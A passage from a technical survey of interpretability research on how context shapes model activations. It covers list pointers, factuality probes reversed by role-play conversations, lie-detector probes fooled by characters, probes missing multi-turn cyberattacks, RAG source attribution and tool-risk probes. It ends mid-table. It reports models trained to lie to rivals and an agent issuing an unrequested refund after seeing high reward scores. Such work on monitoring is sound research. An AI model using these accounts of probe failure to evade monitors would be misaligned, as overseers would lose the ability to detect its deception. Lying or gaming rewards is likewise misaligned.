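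Zhou tested three models on lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." Zhou calculated the average difference between a model's activations on questions about the second fact and on questions about the first. Adding this difference to the activation for a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". Zhou did this for all twelve ordered pairs of facts, and also replaced the whole activation with one from another list. The table shows how often the model answered with the intended fact from the list it was reading.

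| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average difference from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| The same, with facts in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| Replace the whole activation with one from another list | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Add the exact difference from the same list | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length worked at most 0.01% of the time. The address also depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activation was closer to the model's usual activation for the second fact.

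Swapping whole activations helps reconcile pointers with the injectivity theorem. The copied activation came from another list with different names and foods, and by the theorem it almost certainly identifies that list. Yet the model usually answered from the current list and rarely gave the other list's complete answer. The details of the old context were present, probably in $c_C$, but they did not determine the answer. The overlap of up to 80% between later and earlier activations likewise does not establish that a model uses the information carried forward.

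At a later layer, an interpreter can find the content in the activation without the text, but the activation mostly reveals what the model is about to write, which the interpreter could learn by waiting for the next word. In Gemma, the shared pointer stopped working between layers 22 and 23, and at layer 23 a copied activation made the model begin with the other list's answer 67% of the time. At the earlier layer, an interpreter can more easily find which fact the answer came from, and therefore what the model relied on, but naming that fact is harder without the text.

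#### Long lists

Position is unreliable in a long list, and models also use other signals. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts like A and B but with up to 20 groups of facts. They designed the prompts so that each possible signal would lead to a different answer after patching. Position almost fully determined the answer for groups at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighboring groups.

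Two sharper signals compensated. The *lexical* signal carries the thing that the question mentions, such as "the map", and finds whatever is bound to it. The *reflexive* signal points directly to the answer's own token. The researchers modeled the score of group $i$ as a sum of the three:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

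Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals pick out. The positional term is a bell curve whose spread $\sigma$ varies with $i_P$, and the other two terms are single spikes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's probabilities, the sum of the three terms scored 0.95. The positional term alone, replaced by a single spike, scored 0.44, slightly worse than a uniform distribution.

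This weakens the case that an interpreter needs the text to identify what a pointer refers to. Unlike "the second fact", a lexical signal for "the map" or a reflexive one for "Omar" specifies a particular word, which a good verbalizer might be able to name. But the model still needs the text to use a reflexive pointer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer to "cod" into a prompt that did not contain the word, the model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later.

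The balance may change again in longer contexts. As the researchers added more filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal gained influence but became less precise. Ten thousand tokens is still a short context for an agent. None of these studies used real tool outputs, where "the third search result" might be a page long and contain many facts.

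### A test with and without the text

Researchers could measure how much an interpreter gains from seeing the prompt by having several interpreters predict the model's answer from different inputs. One would receive only an activation, another only the prompt, and a third both. A control would receive the activation with the wrong prompt.

Patched runs would separate the readers better than ordinary runs, in which anyone with the prompt can usually work out the right answer and assume that the model will give it. When the activation from prompt A is patched into prompt B, the reader with only the text should answer "Omar", the reader with only the activation might answer "the second person", and only the reader with both should be able to answer "Nadia". Runs in which the model makes natural mistakes would also separate the readers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*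 recommends including such runs in these comparisons, along with a prompt template that the readers have not trained on.

The researchers would then lengthen the context from two facts to hundreds of thousands of tokens and repeat the test at several layers. If the reader with only the activation still did as well as the reader that also had the text, the activation would contain what the interpreter needs in a usable form. If it did increasingly worse than the other reader as the context grew, the missing text would be the likely reason, provided that it had trained on contexts of the same length. Without that training, it might do worse only because it is a weak reader.

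## Whether internal directions keep their meaning during a conversation

Someone can interpret a direction without reading the conversation only if the direction keeps the same meaning throughout. A prompt can rearrange a model's internal representations of the days of the week, and a safety monitor would have a bigger problem if a conversation could similarly change the representations of true and false. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where, over a few turns, answers that had scored as factual came to score as non-factual, and vice versa.

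### Fitting a factuality direction

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct. They filtered the results by hand. Because "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

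Gemma processed each question twice, once with "Yes" as its own reply and once with "No". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was factual. For question $q$ and answer $a$, the regression gives a score, or logit,

$$\phi(q,a)=w^\top h(q,a)+b$$

where $w$ is the factuality direction and $b$ a constant. A positive logit means that the probe classifies the answer as factual. To summarize a set of questions $Q$, Lampinen and colleagues add up how far the factual answer $a_i^+$ scores above the non-factual answer $a_i^-$:

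$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q_i\in Q}\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

The table works this out for two questions with invented logits.

| Question (factual answer) | No conversation | After a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Can an X-ray show chakras? (no) | 3 − (−2) = 5 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? (yes) | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Margin | 8 | −2 |

A negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed. The margin after the conversation is negative even though the factual answer to the second question still scores higher. The margin also stays the same when the scores of both answers change equally. Gemma's logits drifted downward for all answers during one conversation in the study. That drift, as well as any reversal, would have affected a monitor with a fixed cutoff.

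### Opposite day

In one test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every answer. In a scripted reply, the assistant follows this instruction by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples follow, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the announcement, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out questions. The separation shrank considerably after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

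Gemma's own answers also changed, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction may therefore have represented the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary chats is almost always the true one.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how complete this ambiguity can be. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to one is identical to a probe fitted to the other. With rivals they are always opposite, so the two readings of the same probe satisfy

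$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUC}_{\text{expected}}=1$$

Researchers trained a Gemma-2-9B model to lie to rivals. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials then scored an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, where guessing gives 0.5, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit being probed, so the successful probe may have found only a stored copy of it.

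Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions, labeled by what is actually true, to the training set and refitted the direction. They used this more robust direction for the conversations that followed.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One conversation was about whether the model is conscious and came from an earlier paper by one of the researchers. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers included it partly because the correct answers are less debatable than those about consciousness. They inserted each conversation into Gemma's context window as though Gemma had written it, which it hadn't, and then asked their questions.

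The table gives the share of questions that Gemma answered correctly. These figures describe its answers, not the probe's scores.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

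The factuality margin followed the same pattern. It stayed roughly constant for general facts and became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as factuality could be decoded reliably, and persisted through the later layers. An unsupervised method for finding truth directions did no better, and after a conversation it often scored below chance even on general facts.

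So the refitting did not solve the problem, and a monitor that checked only general facts would not have detected it. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence covers few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

### What a reversal might mean

#### The direction measures something other than truth

The refitted direction may track what the current character believes. That would match all the results so far, and nothing in the refitting rules it out. Such a direction would pass the opposite-day training because someone playing opposite day still knows the true answer while giving the false one. It would reverse on chakras because a guru believes what he teaches about them, but it wouldn't reverse on general facts because a guru can also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

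Probes often learn something that merely accompanies truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on three models playing 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The probes scored true and false answers placed after the same character's prompt, and several did worse than chance. In a further test on Llama 3.3 70B, the correct answer always broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Seven of the eight probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, so they were largely detecting whether an answer followed the instruction.

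Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt instructed the model to give the wrong answer. The probe reached an AUC of 0.976 on the Llama characters and never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. It also passed a test in which a character privately held a false belief. One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, which had produced the reversals, so the same model can still carry a signal for what its ordinary assistant persona would hold true while it plays another character.

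Their training resembles the opposite-day refitting, so it is puzzling that the outcomes differ. Von Klinski and colleagues read the activation at the token that ends the reply, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues' characters also came from a short system prompt and answered a single question. They leave long conversations to future work, so it isn't known whether their probe would still work in the conversation about chakras.

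Models may also have several truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific ones. That could explain why answers about chakras reversed while answers about general facts did not.

#### The context rotates the difference between true and false

Geometry shows what a reversal requires. Let $v=h(q,a^+)-h(q,a^-)$ be the difference between the activations for a question's two answers. The question contributes

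$$w^\top v=\|w\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

to the margin, where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's direction and this difference. If context rotates $v$ away from $w$, the signal first weakens, then disappears at 90 degrees, and reverses only beyond that.

Some rotation is normal. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared such differences with and without a background passage in four models. The differences with the passage were nearly perpendicular to those without it in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but the two never matched. Passages that contradicted what the model knew from training caused larger rotations than passages that agreed with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context that should make no difference can move a statement along a truth direction. Neither effect requires the model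 to take on a role or change a belief. But Adarsh and colleagues compared the differences with each other, not with a fixed probe, and their passages averaged well under a thousand words, so they did not test for the reversals seen in conversations.

#### The model represents different answers as true

Gemma's answers fit this explanation, since it got every question about chakras wrong after the chakras conversation. But the change was easy to undo. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side, which should not happen if the model's belief had changed in a settled way. Lampinen and colleagues also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its behavior and the model criticizes its earlier claims. The margin for chakras then moved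 much of the way back, though it did not become positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested more directly whether beliefs change. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to score claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. Prompting changed what the models said but barely changed the scores. Training on in-character answers had nearly as little effect on the scores. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, it raised the false claims by only 0.05 in Llama. The trained Llama defended these claims 14% of the time when challenged.

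Training that produced emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow harmful examples) had a larger effect. In a Llama model trained this way, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. So a model's representation of truth does seem to change in some cases, but usually not during prompted role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, unlike Lampinen and colleagues, but report similar results when they scored them in the model's own reply.

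#### The model is playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues favor this explanation, and their best evidence for it is the argument between two copies. They also tested whether the topic alone was enough. The margin hardly moved after the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversation on the same subject. A story plainly labeled as fiction doesn't put the model in the role of someone who believes it.

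They also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible, and saw a similar reversal. They take this as further support for role-play. The architecture limits what this test can show, because identical tokens produce identical activations no matter who wrote them. The test does rule out the possibility that the reversal came from strange wording Gemma would never have produced.

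The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may take on roles more fully, or the 4-billion model may use long conversations less effectively.

Role-play and a direction that tracks the character's beliefs can occur together, and the combination explains the results better than a change in what the model holds true. This would be fairly good news for monitoring, because a better probe might still find the ordinary assistant's view in the activations. But someone has to choose whose view the probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's because a false answer can harm a user whether or not the model is in character.

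### Steering over many turns

Reading the activation after the answer doesn't show whether it caused the answer. To test causation, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the reply, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". Steering along this direction made "yes" more likely with no conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. With the consciousness questions, steering worked as expected both before and after the conversation, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed this reversal. Since this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't establish that the factuality directions affect behavior.

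Steering can also fail in long conversations without any reversal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen3-8B had to keep expressing a concept for 20 turns. The tests measured the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an average difference between activations | 36% | 10% |
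| The paper's new method | 93% | 80% |
| An instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

The simplest method failed because the model began repeating itself. With the new method, the replies stayed on the concept (95% at first and 98% at the end), so the direction had kept its meaning. Many turns of steered text had made the replies less fluent.

The steering method in *DIAL* (2026), trained only on single replies, scored lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked separately. A related version takes its instruction from a line in the prompt. When that line appeared only in the first turn, this version lost the concept from the second turn onward, even after training with unrelated earlier turns in the context. Changing the format of a list also weakened steering in a web agent, so such failures don't require a long conversation.

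### A probe for missing information

Agents often receive a task in pieces, so a useful monitor would detect when the model still lacks information it needs. Probes can detect this well in single questions, such as a math problem that omits a quantity. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested in *Knowing When Not to Answer* whether probes still work when a user supplies the details over several turns. They built 423 synthetic conversations and labeled each turn underspecified until the user had given enough information.

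The single-question probes had worked best in the middle and late layers, but in three of four models their AUCs in those layers were only 0.20 to 0.55 on the conversations. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tended to rank complete requests as less complete than incomplete ones. The best AUCs, 0.77 to 0.85, came from the first one or two layers and partly reflected surface features of the text. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated too early that the model had enough information, by an average of one to two turns, so a model that relied on them would have stopped asking questions too soon.

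Probes retrained on the conversations scored about 0.93. This may not mean that the information was still there in a new direction, because a classifier that only counted the user's words scored 0.91. How far through the conversation a turn fell was enough to score 0.934, since requests naturally become more complete as a conversation goes on. Among turns with the same number, the retrained probes scored only 0.76 to 0.86. They may therefore have learned how these particular conversations unfold.

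Retraining a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts for the secret-bit game and fitted a new probe for each. On one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while an older probe fitted on a reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same activations. Both probes scored perfectly with allies. Someone who saw only the new probes would have concluded that the prompt had reversed the model's representation.

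Kamiński and colleagues found more direct evidence of a change. The direction separating complete from incomplete requests in conversations lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the subspace spanned by the single-question directions. But angles depend on how the activations are scaled. When they compared different kinds of unanswerable question, a gap between directions that was clear in the raw coordinates disappeared after rescaling.

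### Probes that work on very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long test inputs surrounded a request with computer code and could reach nearly a million tokens.

A probe that averages over tokens loses a short request in such an input. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points higher than the rest. It raises the average by 1 point in a 1,000-token prompt and by about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still takes an average. Kramár and colleagues proposed replacing the average with a maximum:

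$$f=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_k^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$ is used to score every token. Only the highest score for each vector counts, so extra harmless text can't dilute it. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, found a more complicated design based on the same idea.

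| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error over nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, trained on short inputs | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve design, trained on short inputs | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained with long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |

The abstract comparison of 2.53% with 2.38% makes the redesigned probe look nearly as good as training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much. But these are not error rates on long inputs. Each is a weighted average over nine test sets, only two of which contain long inputs:

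$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on test $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues give 5 as the weight for missed attacks, but their own error rates reproduce the published averages only with a weight of 2. (With 5, the two figures would be about 4.2% and 3.9%.) The average hides a lot either way, since a probe that missed 88% of long attacks still scored 3.53%.

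On long inputs, the redesigned probe missed over three times as many attacks as the probe trained on long inputs, but it was still much better than the older design with the same training data. The older probe failed because of how it combined its scores, and a better way of combining them mostly fixed the problem. This suggests that the activations of a harmful request remain recognizable in a very long context, at least when the rest of the context is code.

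Fixing dilution would not fix a reversal, because if the chakras conversation makes false answers score as factual, taking the highest score would only pick out the most misleading token. The multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, are closer to that problem. The redesigned probe missed 32% of them and the probe trained on long inputs missed 29%, although both had multi-turn attacks in their training data. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not fully address multi-turn conversations.

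### How to test whether better probes are enough

The most informative experiment would be to apply the probe of von Klinski and colleagues, without retraining, to the chakras and consciousness conversations in Gemma 3 27B. The model is the same and the probe's code is public, so this would take little work. If factual answers still scored higher at every turn, the reversals would be due to a flaw in the earlier direction. If they didn't, researchers could read both probes at both tokens and gradually lengthen the conversation to find out whether the token or the length caused the reversals.

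A failure would call for a larger test. Researchers could train one probe on many conversations in which the model takes on different roles, labeling each answer by whether it is factually true, and then freeze the probe. They would test it on new topics and new roles, including conversations in which the character is right and the ordinary assistant is wrong, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting the role. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the text would show how much the activations add. Steering along the probe's direction should also shift the answers the same way before and after each conversation.

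An interpreter could use a single frozen probe without knowing what the conversation had been about, provided the probe worked across different kinds of conversation. If every new kind needed its own probe, the interpreter would have to read the conversation to choose one.

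## How retrieved documents, stored memories and tool outputs shape internal states

A model that has read a document can still answer from knowledge stored in its weights. If it reads an article about France and then names Paris as the capital, the answer alone doesn't reveal which source it used. Researchers therefore study prompts in which a document contradicts something the model knows. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false biography in which Mike Tyson was a New York firefighter. If the model is then asked what jobs Tyson has had, "firefighter" must come from the document and "boxer" from the weights.

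### How the two answers compete

Each attention layer has several heads, which look up earlier tokens in parallel. In 2023 Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that some heads promote the answer in the text and others promote the memorized one. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the researchers who introduced the ParaConflict benchmark in 2025 found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably toward either source.

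Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for whole groups of heads. They worked backward from each answer to estimate how much each head $h$ had contributed to it, $R_h$, and compared prompts with a false document to prompts with no document:

$$D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\big[R_h(\text{document's answer})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\big[R_h(\text{remembered answer})\big]$$

They called the 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest $D_h$ "parametric heads". Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Disabling 20 in-context heads when there was a document, or 20 parametric heads when there was none, cut Llama's performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the type of document. Disabling random heads had little effect. With false documents, disabling parametric heads made the model slightly more likely to give the document's answer, as expected if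 the two groups compete.

Disabling in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no document, so the groups are not fully separate. Some in-context heads process the question, while others, called retrieval heads, copy words from the text. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads as heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the word the model is writing, and reports that they make up less than 5% of all heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues hid a poem's title in a biography and forced the retrieval heads to attend to it. Llama scored 93% on reproducing the title, compared with 16% when they forced random heads to attend to it.

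Recall was harder to isolate. When the researchers took the parametric heads' outputs for one person and inserted them while Llama processed a question about another, the model scored only 39% on giving the first person's details, compared with 7% when they used random heads. MLPs may supply much of the remaining information, but the study examined only attention.

### A direction that selects the source

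When a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model has to select one of the two answers. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that made a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and told the model either to ignore the statement or to answer only from it. They could switch the answer between London and Paris by taking two prompts that differed only in this instruction and patching the last token's attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 from one into the other. But "London" did not become likely until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source and later layers retrieve the answer.

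The researchers then trained a single direction $u$, of length one, to carry this choice at layer 16. To control the model, they replaced the activation's component along $u$ with a fixed value $c$:

$$\tilde h = h-(u^\top h)\,u+c\,u$$

Setting $c$ to 6 made the model follow the document, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, steering got the fine-tuned model to give both answers correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the instruction and no steering. Steering along the same direction reached 73% in the version of Llama without fine-tuning, much better than that version did with instructions. Gemma 2 and Mistral each had their own similar direction.

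An interpreter could compute $u^\top h$ without the document, and the result would indicate which source the model was using but not what its answer was. However, the readings that Minder and colleagues report come from prompts that told the model which source to use. Steering also worked without such an instruction, but this doesn't establish that the direction's value without steering predicts the source in an ordinary retrieval system. The models also did better when they could copy the answer than when they had to reason from the document, for example by working out (5 + 1)/2 after being told that 5 + 1 = 8.

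Whether a model copies from a document or answers from memory may depend partly on activations at the document's own tokens. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) compared activations at a false answer, such as "Americas" as the location of an Antarctic ridge, when it appeared in a relevant sentence and in an irrelevant one. Adding a large multiple of the average difference at that word made Gemma 2 2B ignore a false document and give the correct remembered answer up to 66% of the time, compared with almost never before. Subtracting a small multiple made it copy, up to 34% of the time, from vague text that it would normally ignore.

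They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, because it took a tenth as much steering strength and worked at more positions, while restoring recall made the text less fluent. However, recall had the higher success rate. Both effects were much weaker in a model with a billion parameters (25% and 15%).

A model's answer may come from neither the retrieved document nor its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers placed a passage before questions that six models could otherwise answer. The models did not give the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. A passage about medieval poetry could therefore stop a model from correctly naming a film's director without supplying another name. A probe that labels every answer as either "document" or "memory" would have no correct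 label for such a case.

### Identifying the source of an answer

Kahardipraja and colleagues built a probe of this kind from the retrieval heads. For a candidate answer $t$, they calculated how strongly each head's output at the last token pushes the model toward writing $t$, written $\ell_h(t)$ here, and learned a weight $w_h$ for each head:

$$s(t)=\sum_{h} w_h\,\ell_h(t)$$

A high score means $t$ comes from the document. For the question "Where does llama originate from?", the probe classified "Meta" as coming from the document, and "South America" and "Africa" as remembered. Its AUC was 95% for Llama, 98% for Mistral and 94% for Gemma 2. The probe needs the heads' outputs and a candidate answer, but not the document.

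The same heads' attention weights also indicate where in the document the answer came from. The highest combined weight fell on the correct token 97% of the time in Llama and 84% in Gemma 2. But the weights give only a position, such as token 212. As with the pointers that models use to answer questions about lists, the interpreter needs the text to find out what is at that position.

In all of the probe's training and test questions, the document contradicts the model's memory. In ordinary use the two must often agree, and then both kinds of head may push toward the same word. The probe could classify "Paris" as coming from the document even though the model would give the same answer without it. The question of whether the answer came from the document or from memory may then have no single correct reply.

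### Detecting answers the document doesn't support

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the practice of searching for relevant documents and placing them in the context window before the model answers. Models still add details that the documents don't support. To detect this, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens. A model first processes the documents, the question and the answer. A sparse autoencoder converts the activation at each answer token into features $z_{t,j}$, and RAGLens takes the highest value of each feature across the answer. It keeps the features that are most informative about human labels and combines them as

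$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{unsupported})=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j\big(\max_t z_{t,j}\big)$$

where each $f_j$ is a learned curve. An auditor can therefore see how much each feature contributed to a warning.

RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 on answers that Llama 2 7B wrote for the RAGTruth benchmark, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method, which also uses internal signals. The gap was smaller in other tests, and smallest for the 13-billion-parameter model on the Dolly benchmark, where the scores were 0.86 and 0.84.

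RAGLens depends on the retrieved document even though it receives neither the document nor the activations at the document's tokens. The model must have processed the document for the answer's activations to reflect a mismatch between the two. Xiong and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature for precise numbers that the text doesn't support. A news story said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving a year. The model's summary said January 1, 2021, and the feature was strongly active on that date. When the researchers kept the summary and added "2021" to the story, the activation dropped. When they added "2023" instead, it stayed high.

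The feature seems to respond to a conflict with text in the context window, so low activity doesn't mean that a claim is true or has a source. In answer to a question about candy thermometers, the model had written that candy reaches the soft-ball stage at 245 to 250 degrees Fahrenheit, a range that one passage gave for the firm-ball stage. The feature became less active when the researchers changed that passage to match the answer, although another passage gave 235 to 240 degrees for the soft-ball stage. It also became less active when they removed all the passages, which left the model's range without support. These are individual examples of one feature, and other features may behave differently.

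RAGLens can also assess answers that a different model wrote. It must then be detecting the reading model's own comparison of the answer with the document, rather than traces of how the answer was produced, because the reading model didn't produce it. The reading model can make that comparison only if it is given the document.

The comparison with text-based methods is fairly weak. Xiong and colleagues asked each model to judge in writing whether an answer was faithful to the document, and RAGLens did better using the same model's activations. But Llama 2 7B's written verdicts on RAGTruth were no better than chance, so they were easy to beat. A much stronger model that read the document and the answer would have been a harder test. RAGLens's performance also depends on the kind of task. When Xiong and colleagues trained it on news summaries, using Llama 2 7B, it had an AUC of 0.83 on question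 answering but only 0.64 on descriptions of structured data, which is closer to what many tools return.

### Reading activations before a tool call

An agent must also decide whether it needs a document or tool. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Tatsat and Shater of Barclays, presents a toolkit that reads activations just before each step. One of its probes predicts whether the step requires a tool. Another predicts whether the next tool action is low risk (such as looking something up), medium risk (writing a file) or high risk (sending an email or running a command).

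The toolkit averages activations over the last 32 tokens, converts them into sparse autoencoder features at several layers, and applies a linear probe. Tatsat and Shater also trained probes on the raw activations. The table also lists the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which can be calculated from the example counts they report for the autoencoder probes.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
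|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed: raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool needed: always "yes" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Risk: autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk: raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk: always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The raw activations gave better predictions than the autoencoder features throughout, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder version because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. Its accuracy on risk is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "low" would be right for about 89% of GPT-OSS's examples. However, it identified 49 of that model's 69 high-risk actions, all of which that rule would miss.

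They also tried the probes, without retraining, on a public benchmark of function calls. The tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The published error rates make it possible to work out how hard this was. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of needed calls, made an unnecessary call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and was wrong on 16.4% of steps overall. If $p$ is the share of steps that needed no tool, then

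$$0.563\,p+0.108\,(1-p)=0.164$$

so $p$ is about 12%, and Gemma's error rates give almost the same figure. Always answering "yes" would therefore have been right about 88% of the time. The probe did no better than that on GPT-OSS and did worse on Gemma, so accuracy gives no evidence that it transferred.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects the model's decision. The labels come from the correct next action in the dataset, not from what the model went on to do. When GPT-OSS ran on the original dataset, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these failures, which makes it useful for catching omissions. But the probe flagged 74% of all steps that needed a tool, so it seems to have done about equally well whether or not the model was about to call one. That would fit a probe that detects properties of the request, as would the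 labels of its strongest features, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

Tatsat and Shater did not report results for a classifier that read only the preceding text, which would have been a good check. When they set the strongest features to zero, the probe's prediction changed on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS. This shows the probe relied on those features, but the researchers say that testing whether the model relies on them would require interventions while it generates text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses causal interventions and separates information about the request from the internal state that controls the tool call.

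### Tracing an action through the history

Agentic attribution, the method that Qian and colleagues introduced in *The Why Behind the Action*, doesn't read activations. It takes a finished run and measures how each part of the history changed the probability of the final action. Let $C_1,\dots,C_i$ be the first $i$ parts, such as the user's request, a retrieved memory or a tool's output, and let $a$ be the action. The gain from part $i$ is

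$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

Qian and colleagues open with the example of a customer who asks for an update on a delayed shipment. The agent issues a refund the customer did not request. No error occurs and the customer may be pleased, so a search for failures would find nothing. But the agent's memory contained a record that earlier refunds had received high scores. Qian and colleagues use the case as an illustration and give no measurements, so the numbers below are invented.

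| History revealed so far | Log-probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
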